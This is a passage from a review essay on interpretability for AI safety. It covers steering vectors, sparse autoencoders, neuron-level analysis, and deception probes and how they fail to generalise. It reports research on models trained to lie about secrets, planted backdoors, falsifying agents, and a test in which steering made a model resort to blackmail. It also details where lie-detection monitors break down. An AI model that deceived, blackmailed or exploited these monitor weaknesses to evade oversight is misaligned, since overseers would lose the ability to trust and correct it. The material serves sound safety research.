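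These predictions succeeded, but Park and colleagues do not cover intermediate-layer activations, where developers usually apply probes and steering vectors. Many safety properties are also harder to define than a choice between two words; for example, no pair of tokens differs only in whether the speaker is being deceptive.

Some of the geometric evidence may be weaker than it looks. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal, and tested it on more than 900 concepts. The LessWrong forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and regular shapes reported in both papers appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Right angles are easy to get in spaces with thousands of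 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The test of whether word pairs line up is more convincing because it includes random pairs as a control.

### Why training might produce directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked why a model would learn such directions. They used a simplified picture of language in which a text determines the values of some yes-or-no concepts but not others, and the next token depends on all of them.

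Suppose a text does not reveal whether a person is male or female, and that this is independent of whether the person is royal. A well-trained model should then give the same odds of male to female in both cases:

λ·(γ(king) − γ(queen)) = λ·(γ(man) − γ(woman))

If this is true for every such text, the two differences must be equal, except for any part that cannot be detected from these texts' activations. The reasoning is much like the explanation that word analogies work because of matching ratios.

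Concepts in real text are often correlated, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument. When a text determines which word of a pair is correct, the model has to give the wrong word a probability close to zero, which requires a very large product. They prove that, in a simplified part of the training problem, gradient descent keeps increasing these products in a way that turns the differences for all word pairs towards one direction.

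In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept were almost parallel, with an average cosine of at least 0.97 (1 means exactly parallel). For LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues averaged the differences between the model's activations for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences, then compared this average with the directions from word pairs. It aligned best with the directions for related language concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations. They suggest that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension.

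Jiang and colleagues' derivation gives developers a reason to expect a new model to represent concepts as directions, because it depends on the training objective rather than a particular architecture. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, two models with identical output probabilities share the same linear properties. But new models are valuable because their outputs differ from those of earlier models, so the theorem does not apply to them. Neither result shows that a direction found by a probe in an old model will still be right in a new one. The derivation also does not cover the later training that teaches models to follow instructions or solve problems.

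Later work has found exceptions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) notes that some features are not linear in one dimension. For example, a model might need more than a line to represent the days of the week, because a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, whereas a circle can keep every pair of consecutive days equally close. On a circle of radius 1, steering halfway from Monday to Thursday in a straight line leads to a point only 0.22 from the centre, far from both Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along the curve instead and finds that the model's outputs then change smoothly from the starting point to the target.

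A feature can also be stored as a direction without being easy to read with a linear probe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats these as separate parts of the hypothesis and proves that non-linear methods can recover features under conditions where linear ones can't. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses. Evidence for one of them may not support the one a given tool needs. For example, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* explains that steering without side effects also requires that the directions of unrelated concepts do not interfere.

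The derivations explain why the odds of one kind of output over another should be linear in the activations, but they do not settle what a direction represents. One would expect the same linearity if probes detect statistics of the model's possible answers, as *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* proposes, rather than concepts such as truth.

### Steering as a change of belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) uses the linear representation hypothesis to predict how much a given amount of steering will change a model's behaviour. It treats the model as if it had a degree of belief in a concept, such as a narcissistic persona. In this account, examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, while steering changes the concept's probability before any evidence.

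For steering strength *α* and *N* examples, the formula is

log odds = b + sα + gN^r

Here *b* is the starting point, *s* is the effect of one unit of steering, and *g* and *r* control how quickly the effect of examples grows. Because *r* is below 1, each new example adds less than the one before. The probability of behaviour that fits the concept is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

Suppose *b* = −4, *s* = 2 and there are no examples. Equal increases in steering then have very unequal effects:

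| Steering strength | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |

This is the predicted S-shaped response. The formula also predicts how many examples will bring the probability to 50 percent. With *g* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, this takes 16 examples without steering, because √16 = 4 cancels the starting value of −4. A steering strength of 1 reduces that number to four.

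Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt, and steered with a difference of averages. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. For the number of examples at which behaviour would switch, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.97. Results were similar on a task where the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news.

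The formula has four adjustable parameters for each persona, and most of the steering strengths held back for testing presumably lay between those used for fitting. A close match is therefore weaker evidence for the formula than it would be on a new persona or model with the parameters fixed in advance. An S-shaped curve is also weak evidence for an account based on beliefs, because any account in which steering adds steadily to the log odds predicts one.

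However, the predictions held only within a moderate range of steering strengths, and steering usually worked in just one or a few layers. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini, perhaps because they represent the concept differently or because the recipe did not find a suitable vector. The formula describes average behaviour, so developers can't use it to predict how reliably steering will work on a particular prompt.

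Still, the account predicts that a small increase in steering, or a few more examples in a prompt, can change a model's behaviour abruptly. Developers who test only low strengths might wrongly conclude that a vector does almost nothing. Long prompts full of harmful examples can overcome a model's safety training, and the formula could help developers estimate when that will happen.

It does not resolve the main doubt about the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, which is that the vectors might have weakened the model's ethics as well as its awareness of being tested. The response could follow an S-shaped curve whether or not they did.

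### Predicting which features will steer

To learn what a feature does, Anthropic has examined which later features in the model it influences. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to text about green and seem to promote words for green. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

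The features' connections explained the difference. The feature that had no effect fed mostly into features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, while the other fed into features for naming colours. The researchers therefore predicted that the first would matter if they asked for green's numerical code. When they suppressed it on that question, the answer changed from green's code to blue's.

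They then collected 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike by the usual descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, with a score of 0 if it always put the right one first and 0.5 if it guessed at random:

| Information given to Claude | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that most activate the feature | 0.457 |
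| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, a score of 0.355 puts the right feature between second and third place on average, compared with third for guessing. The improvement is modest, the sample is small, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary. In a blackmail test on Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the method picked out one of several features related to desperation. That feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to be about discussing it. Of these features, only the one the method picked made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

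The poor results for the usual descriptions matter at least as much as the improvement. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic argued that its features were probably not about ethics because the texts that activated them were not. In the new test, relying on such texts was little better than guessing. This makes Anthropic's argument less persuasive, although the texts may be more informative in ordinary cases, since the researchers deliberately chose features that looked alike.

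### Support for a mechanism and support for a tool

A tool can fail even if the mechanism it relies on exists. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss used in contrast-consistent search does not single out truth, so the method can't be trusted to find a truth direction even if the model represents truth as one.

Developers who cite the linear representation hypothesis in support of a deception probe still need evidence that deception has a direction at the layer they use, and that their data distinguish it from other directions. Derivations of the hypothesis make such a direction more plausible for concepts that affect the choice of the next word, but provide no evidence that the developers' data identify it. Sparse autoencoders require even more evidence, because they assume that an activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions and that training without labels will find them.

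## Sparse autoencoders and the dispute over their rationale

Researchers used probes and steering vectors before anyone had derived why they should work. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers started from a hypothesis about why single neurons are hard to interpret, then chose a method that ought to succeed if the hypothesis was true.

### Superposition

Many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The superposition hypothesis explains such neurons by proposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

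Suppose two neurons have to store three features, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, adds up the products, and replaces a negative result with zero:

| Active features | Activation | Raw readings | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
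| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reads a feature at full strength when it is active alone, at half strength when two are active, and not at all when all three are. If each feature is independently active on 1 percent of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 1 percent of the inputs where any is active. The network can therefore represent a third feature with little loss of accuracy.

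In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022), Anthropic researchers showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

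### Why sparse coding should recover the features

In the example, an activation has two numbers but depends on three unknown feature strengths, so many combinations of strengths fit it. The activation (1, 0) could come from the first feature alone at strength 1, or from the first at strength 2 with the other two each at strength 1. If features are rarely active, the single-feature combination is far more likely. Its strengths also have the smaller sum, which the penalty in SAE training favours.

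Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They avoided more powerful algorithms partly because these might recover features that the model could not use. An SAE's encoder resembles one of the model's MLP layers, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features. Training also ignores how a feature affects the model's output, so those effects can serve as an independent check on what the feature means.

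The theory included no test for whether an autoencoder was working. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure and found none that satisfied them. They also took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

Bricken and colleagues had already found that a neuron can be mixed, meaning that it responds to several features, without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D. The features never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training will therefore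 favor the mixed neuron. They concluded that designing language models without superposition would not make their neurons fully interpretable. But the example also means that a mixed neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition.

### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty can favour a wrong dictionary when one concept implies another. Every lie about test results is a lie, for instance. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to its activation whenever it lies and a further (0, 1) if the lie is about test results. Out of 100 lies, 20 are about test results. The table compares the true dictionary with one that replaces (0, 1) by a diagonal direction of length one:

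| | True dictionary: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Wrong dictionary: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each of 80 other lies, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for each of 20 lies about tests, (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| Total penalty | 120 | 108 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training favors the sparser one, which is the wrong one. Its first feature is active on 80 of the lies but inactive on the 20 about test results, because the second feature has absorbed them. Somebody who read the texts that activate the first feature would find a lie in every one and reasonably name the feature "lying", but a monitor based on it would miss a fifth of the lies.

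More data would not correct this, since the wrong dictionary has the lower loss. Penalising the number of active features instead of their size would not correct it either, because the true dictionary needs two features for a lie about tests and the wrong one needs only one. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Features that seemed to track a word's first letter did not activate on particular words that began with that letter.

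The theory helped in this respect. Anyone who understands the loss can predict that a general feature is likely to miss special cases common enough to get their own features. Developers can then test those cases.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on data unlike their training data. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on similar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, where the team had hoped SAEs would have an advantage. The team then made SAE research a lower priority, and later turned more broadly to pragmatic methods.

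*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested probes on 113 datasets. Some tests involved few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or shifts in the data, where meaningful features might be expected to help. SAE probes sometimes outperformed the ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding SAEs to those methods gave no consistent improvement.

These results are less surprising given that an SAE computes its coefficients from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks. An SAE can help a probe only by making the relevant information easier to find, and with enough labelled examples a probe finds it without the SAE.

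AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. The difference of averages was among the best methods for detection, and prompting the model worked best for steering. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that many of the SAE features in AxBench had the wrong names. A language model had written those names after reading texts on which each feature was active. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They discarded features with little direct effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches.

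They then steered Gemma-2-9B with those features, at two layers, while the model carried out 20 unrelated instructions for each. As in AxBench, another language model rated every response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three gives a score of zero, so a method that mentions baseball but produces gibberish scores zero.

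With the new names, features from several forums steered the model about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of further training, did in AxBench. Prompting still worked better, but most of the gap closed when the judge rated only whether the concept appeared. Removing the filter for direct effects on the output made only a modest difference, which suggests that features chosen by correlation often influenced the model too.

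The comparison favours the SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one setting for all, and because they began with the features that best matched a tag. Their results therefore show that SAEs contain good steering directions for some topics, but not that an SAE will have one for the concept a developer needs. Their method also requires labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

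A more basic doubt is whether training an SAE's dictionary matters much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs in the way that exposed guided backpropagation, but randomises the tool instead of the model. One version fixes the dictionary directions at random values and trains only the encoder. Another freezes the encoder instead. Both did only modestly worse than fully trained SAEs when their reconstructions replaced the model's real activations. A third version, whose directions could move a little from their random starting points, matched trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. When probes used the five best features, the frozen versions scored only 3 to 8 percent lower than trained SAEs.

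An SAE has so many directions that even if they were random, some would correlate with almost any property, and a probe that picks the best five would find them. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The scores don't show that it has failed to find them either, because a test that random directions nearly pass can't distinguish the two cases.

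Reconstruction scores can also make an SAE look better than it is. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a leading SAE's reconstructions usually made a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A small increase in loss can undo a lot of training because loss gets much harder to reduce as models improve. Going from 2.0 to 1.5 is much harder than going from 5.0 to 4.5. An SAE that captured only a tenth of the features might therefore raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that converting the loss into computing power is difficult and nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality. The estimate is for SAEs from 2024, and later ones may lose less.

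### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Benchmark scores average over many features, but the best-known evidence for SAEs is striking individual features. In 2024 Anthropic reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and flattery. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce such results with public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 32,000 features at each of 32 layers.

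The basic results held up. A feature at layer 18 named "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences increasingly related to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Strengthening more abstract features also worked. One for regret and sadness turned a cheerful sentence about summer gloomy, and another made the model write in hypotheticals.

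Other features did not match their names. A layer 29 feature named "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. A feature for Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". One for hazards and influential experiences also responded to a photographer's exposure settings, and one for climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens.

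Names also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five features whose names mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues listed ten terms for each name, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and measured how strongly every feature responded to each list. The feature with the matching name had the strongest response to only two of the five lists. A feature for drinks such as wine and coffee did not respond to the word "coffee" alone, but did respond to "cup of poison".

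The effect of steering depended on its strength in ways that the features' names did not indicate. When the researchers steered mildly with a tennis feature, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. When they doubled the strength, it changed to tennis.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their study can't show how common these failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if developers want to use the method for safety. Many of the failures concern the feature's name more than the feature itself. Llama may well represent the letters "coff", in which case the SAE found something real and the language model that named it gave it the wrong name. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's finding that better names make the same features much more useful. But an overseer who picks a feature because it is named "deception" is relying on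 the name, and can't tell from a few sensible examples whether that name is accurate.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Most of these comparisons start from a concept chosen in advance. Developers who can name a property and collect examples of it can train a probe. An SAE is more useful when they don't know what to look for, because it needs no labels and gives them a list of candidates to investigate.

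Anthropic used SAEs in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for features that had become more active during training. A probe could have measured such a change only if someone had already thought to test for it.

The weaknesses of SAEs do less harm here. If a feature has a misleading name, investigators waste time on a false lead, but they will find the mistake when they check it by other means. Absorption can even help, since investigators would want to find a separate feature for lies about test results. However, such a search can't support the claim that a model has no hidden problems, because the dictionary may lack the relevant feature or investigators may overlook it among tens of thousands of others.

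Simple methods may compete with SAEs here as well. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found SAEs promising for spotting spurious correlations and bad labels in datasets, then got similar results without SAEs. Some researchers also used SAEs to find the planted hidden goal in the blind search, but a clever text search might have worked as well.

### The return to single neurons

SAEs would be less necessary if neurons were already interpretable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that describing a model's computation takes about as few MLP neurons as SAE features. In November 2026, two Anthropic researchers went further and questioned the reasons for abandoning neurons.

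Each MLP neuron computes one number and multiplies it by a fixed vector, then adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron is thus a small steering vector that the model applies to itself in certain contexts. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at the texts that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what it adds, and used this to test three objections:

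| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| One neuron responds to several unrelated things | In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once |
| Layers represent the same concept differently | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Changing a fact usually took many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts |

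The researchers checked these findings by switching neurons off or by moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the fourth evangelist. An automatically generated description of the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John.

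The 1 percent figure measures only how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment, which is narrower than the original objection. The John neuron doesn't do this, since it has one clear effect on what the model writes next, but anyone who used it to detect passages about the Bible would also flag passages about hacking. The figure also depends on the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to interpret the output vectors, and on what counts as unrelated.

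In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in open-weight models. Without training anything, they or a Claude agent chose neurons based on which texts activate them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer the models worked about as well as trained methods.

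Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted, such as backdoors, which are responses that a secret trigger sets off. When Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how.

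So neurons have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAEs. They are weaker than a trained classifier when labels exist, but useful for finding things without labels. Unlike SAEs, they are part of the model itself and need no separate training. The audits looked for planted behaviours by comparing a model with its original version. A developer looking for an aim that arose gradually during the main training would have no clean original for comparison.

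### How clean are neurons?

The strongest claims about neurons come from the interpretability company Goodfire. Nick Cammarata, who with Chris Olah found one of the first examples of supposed superposition, now thinks they misread it. In an image classifier, a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that no later neuron uses that combination. He also retrained the classifier with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and the share of interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost zero to between 99 and 100 percent.

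Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Much of the rest comes from neurons that began responding to related text during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". By comparison, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their 2023 model an interpretability score of zero out of 14. Cammarata calls the audits behind the 90 percent estimate preliminary and says the figure depends on what counts as one function and how many weak activations are included.

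In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a larger Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations among the chosen experts' neurons, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A second model used those descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

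Writing such texts is a demanding test because it requires predicting how a neuron will respond to new text. Distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text is much easier, and the description "coffee" would pass that test for a neuron that responds to "coff". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are mixed, and their descriptions work best for strong activations.

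*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the LessWrong forum, questions how far the result about weak activations applies. It measured the share of neurons that 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9 percent. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in the Gemma 3 family. But because larger models have many more neurons, the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also has an additional expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If that expert is counted, the share they kept rises from 7.8 to about 18 percent.

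A computation may be too large for anyone to follow even if each of its neurons is clear. A person who spent one second on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than three days for a single token. AI agents could read faster, but the auditor would then have to trust their summaries.

### What is left of the theory

The evidence from neurons counts against superposition in the MLP layers, where Bricken and colleagues first applied SAEs, but much less against superposition in the residual stream, where researchers trained most later SAEs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or 458,752 neurons, which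 write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Even if each neuron represented a single feature, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to one another, so reading one neuron's contribution would pick up some of the others'.

SAEs also assume that features combine by addition and that a larger coefficient means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both assumptions. He trained a steering vector that made a model do four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each produced one task but whose sum produced an unrelated third. Since he trained the vectors to behave this way, they don't show that the model's own features do. But they show that changing a direction's strength can change its effect to a different one, so a feature tested at one strength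 may not keep its meaning at another.

SAEs have proved least useful for detecting known concepts, because a linear probe usually does this better. Their value for steering is still disputed. AxBench found that SAEs steered poorly, and Jørgensen and Hansen later recovered much of the missing performance, but only with labels and for well-chosen features. SAEs have proved most useful for generating hypotheses. This use also depends least on the theory behind SAEs, because investigators can check each hypothesis without assuming that the dictionary is correct.

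The theory gave researchers a good reason to build SAEs and a way to predict one of their failures, absorption. It also made features with plausible names look like discoveries about the model before anyone had compared them with random directions. With or without the theory, a developer who wants to use an SAE feature as a monitor has to test it on labelled examples, including special cases that another feature may have absorbed. Researchers don't yet know whether SAEs are worth training for discovery. They could find out by giving some auditors trained SAEs, others SAEs with random dictionaries, and others only the model's neurons, then comparing how often each group finds the same planted behaviour.

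## Whether good results carry over to new data and new models

Developers who test a monitor on labelled examples learn how well it does on examples of that kind, but in use it has to handle other kinds of text and, within months, a different model. Pragmatists expect a well-chosen test to predict fairly well how the monitor will cope with such changes. People who want explanations expect unforeseen failures, and supporters of stricter validation expect wider tests to expose those failures in time. Deception probes are a good case for comparing these expectations because several teams have now tried the same few probes on data that the probes' makers did not choose.

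### Deception probes on familiar lies

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a linear probe for strategic deception that many later studies use for comparison. They gave a model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and fitted the probe to tell the two cases apart. A reply's score is the average of the probe's scores for its tokens. They reported that the probe detected at least 96 percent of deceptive replies, with false alarms on 1 percent of harmless ones.

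In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1 percent of all tokens in harmless replies would score above it, although the probe judges whole replies. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 100 tokens each, all with low scores, and two more have 10 tokens each, all with high scores. Only 20 of the 9,820 tokens, or 0.2 percent, score high, so the threshold falls among the low scores and the probe wrongly flags both short replies, or 2 percent of all the replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive replies. Rerunning the experiment was enough to find this error, without a theory of deception or new data.

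Researchers often report a probe's AUROC instead. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used a probe on that model's activations to detect falsified work. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 56.8 percent of the falsifying agents when false alarms were limited to 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when they were limited to 1 percent. Because the probe didn't use Gemini's own activations, it must also have recognised the falsification from the transcripts.

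### Lies of other kinds

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, was a broader test. It includes lies that models told on instruction and lies that researchers had trained them to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that the Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy on it was often close to chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed.

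Such results are hard to interpret because a model trained to call the sky green may not be lying. It may believe the claim or repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have a secret and deny it, and kept only the replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the secret. One secret was a belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model wrote "je suis allée", the form for a female speaker. When a user asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

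The table gives balanced accuracy on these trained lies and on lies that the models told because a prompt led them to:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues refitted each detector for every model, so reusing old weights on a new model can't explain the drop. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

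The two probes failed for different reasons. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was still near chance when the researchers merely instructed a model to keep the secret about gender, so it detected this style of lie poorly whether the model was instructed or trained to lie. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the instructed version (0.85), which suggests that training the model to lie weakened the probe. The threshold was also part of the problem. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but the threshold that suited ordinary replies was wrong for these. Developers could reset it only if they had labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

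In the same study, the method for fitting the detectors carried over to new models much better than to new kinds of lie. Cooney and colleagues fitted detectors to 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and prompted lies were generally easier to detect in the more capable ones.

Probes also do worse on role-play. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models play characters who reject established facts, such as an ancient astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. They counted a reply as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition of a lie is debatable, since an actor in character is not lying, but a user who believes the reply is misled either way. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated true replies from false ones well, with AUROCs between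 0.86 and 0.94. But in that comparison only the false replies followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of reply after the same character prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 on Llama 3.3 70B, and the "did you lie?" probe's fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with the same Llama model. Probes trained on one type of truth, such as facts about the world, worked on four others, including logic, ethics and events in fiction. They were almost useless (about 0.55) when the model changed a correct answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and when the user had asked for and expected false statements. But a single probe trained on all these types together did well on every one. So this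 model has a general direction for truth, but training on narrow data does not find it.

Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. Probes trained on the other types of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. The further training had made the model's representations of sycophantic and other falsehoods less alike, so refitting a probe on the same examples did not restore its ability to detect sycophantic answers.

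In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue against aiming for a universal deception probe. They found that the choice of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6 percent of the variation in its performance. Their best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match, though this works only for kinds that someone has thought of.

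*Telling FIBS* draws the opposite lesson and tries to make a general detector by using more varied training data and probes that combine information from many layers and tokens. It reports that these probes detect sabotage effectively, including in long records of agents at work, which are unlike most of the training examples. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) is also encouraging, because the people evaluating the probes had not built the dishonesty themselves. They tested models whose developers had trained them to withhold or distort information on certain topics. Probes detected the false answers effectively and took little compute. However, asking the same model to classify its own answer also worked well, so any probe should have to beat that baseline.

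### Misuse probes for Gemini

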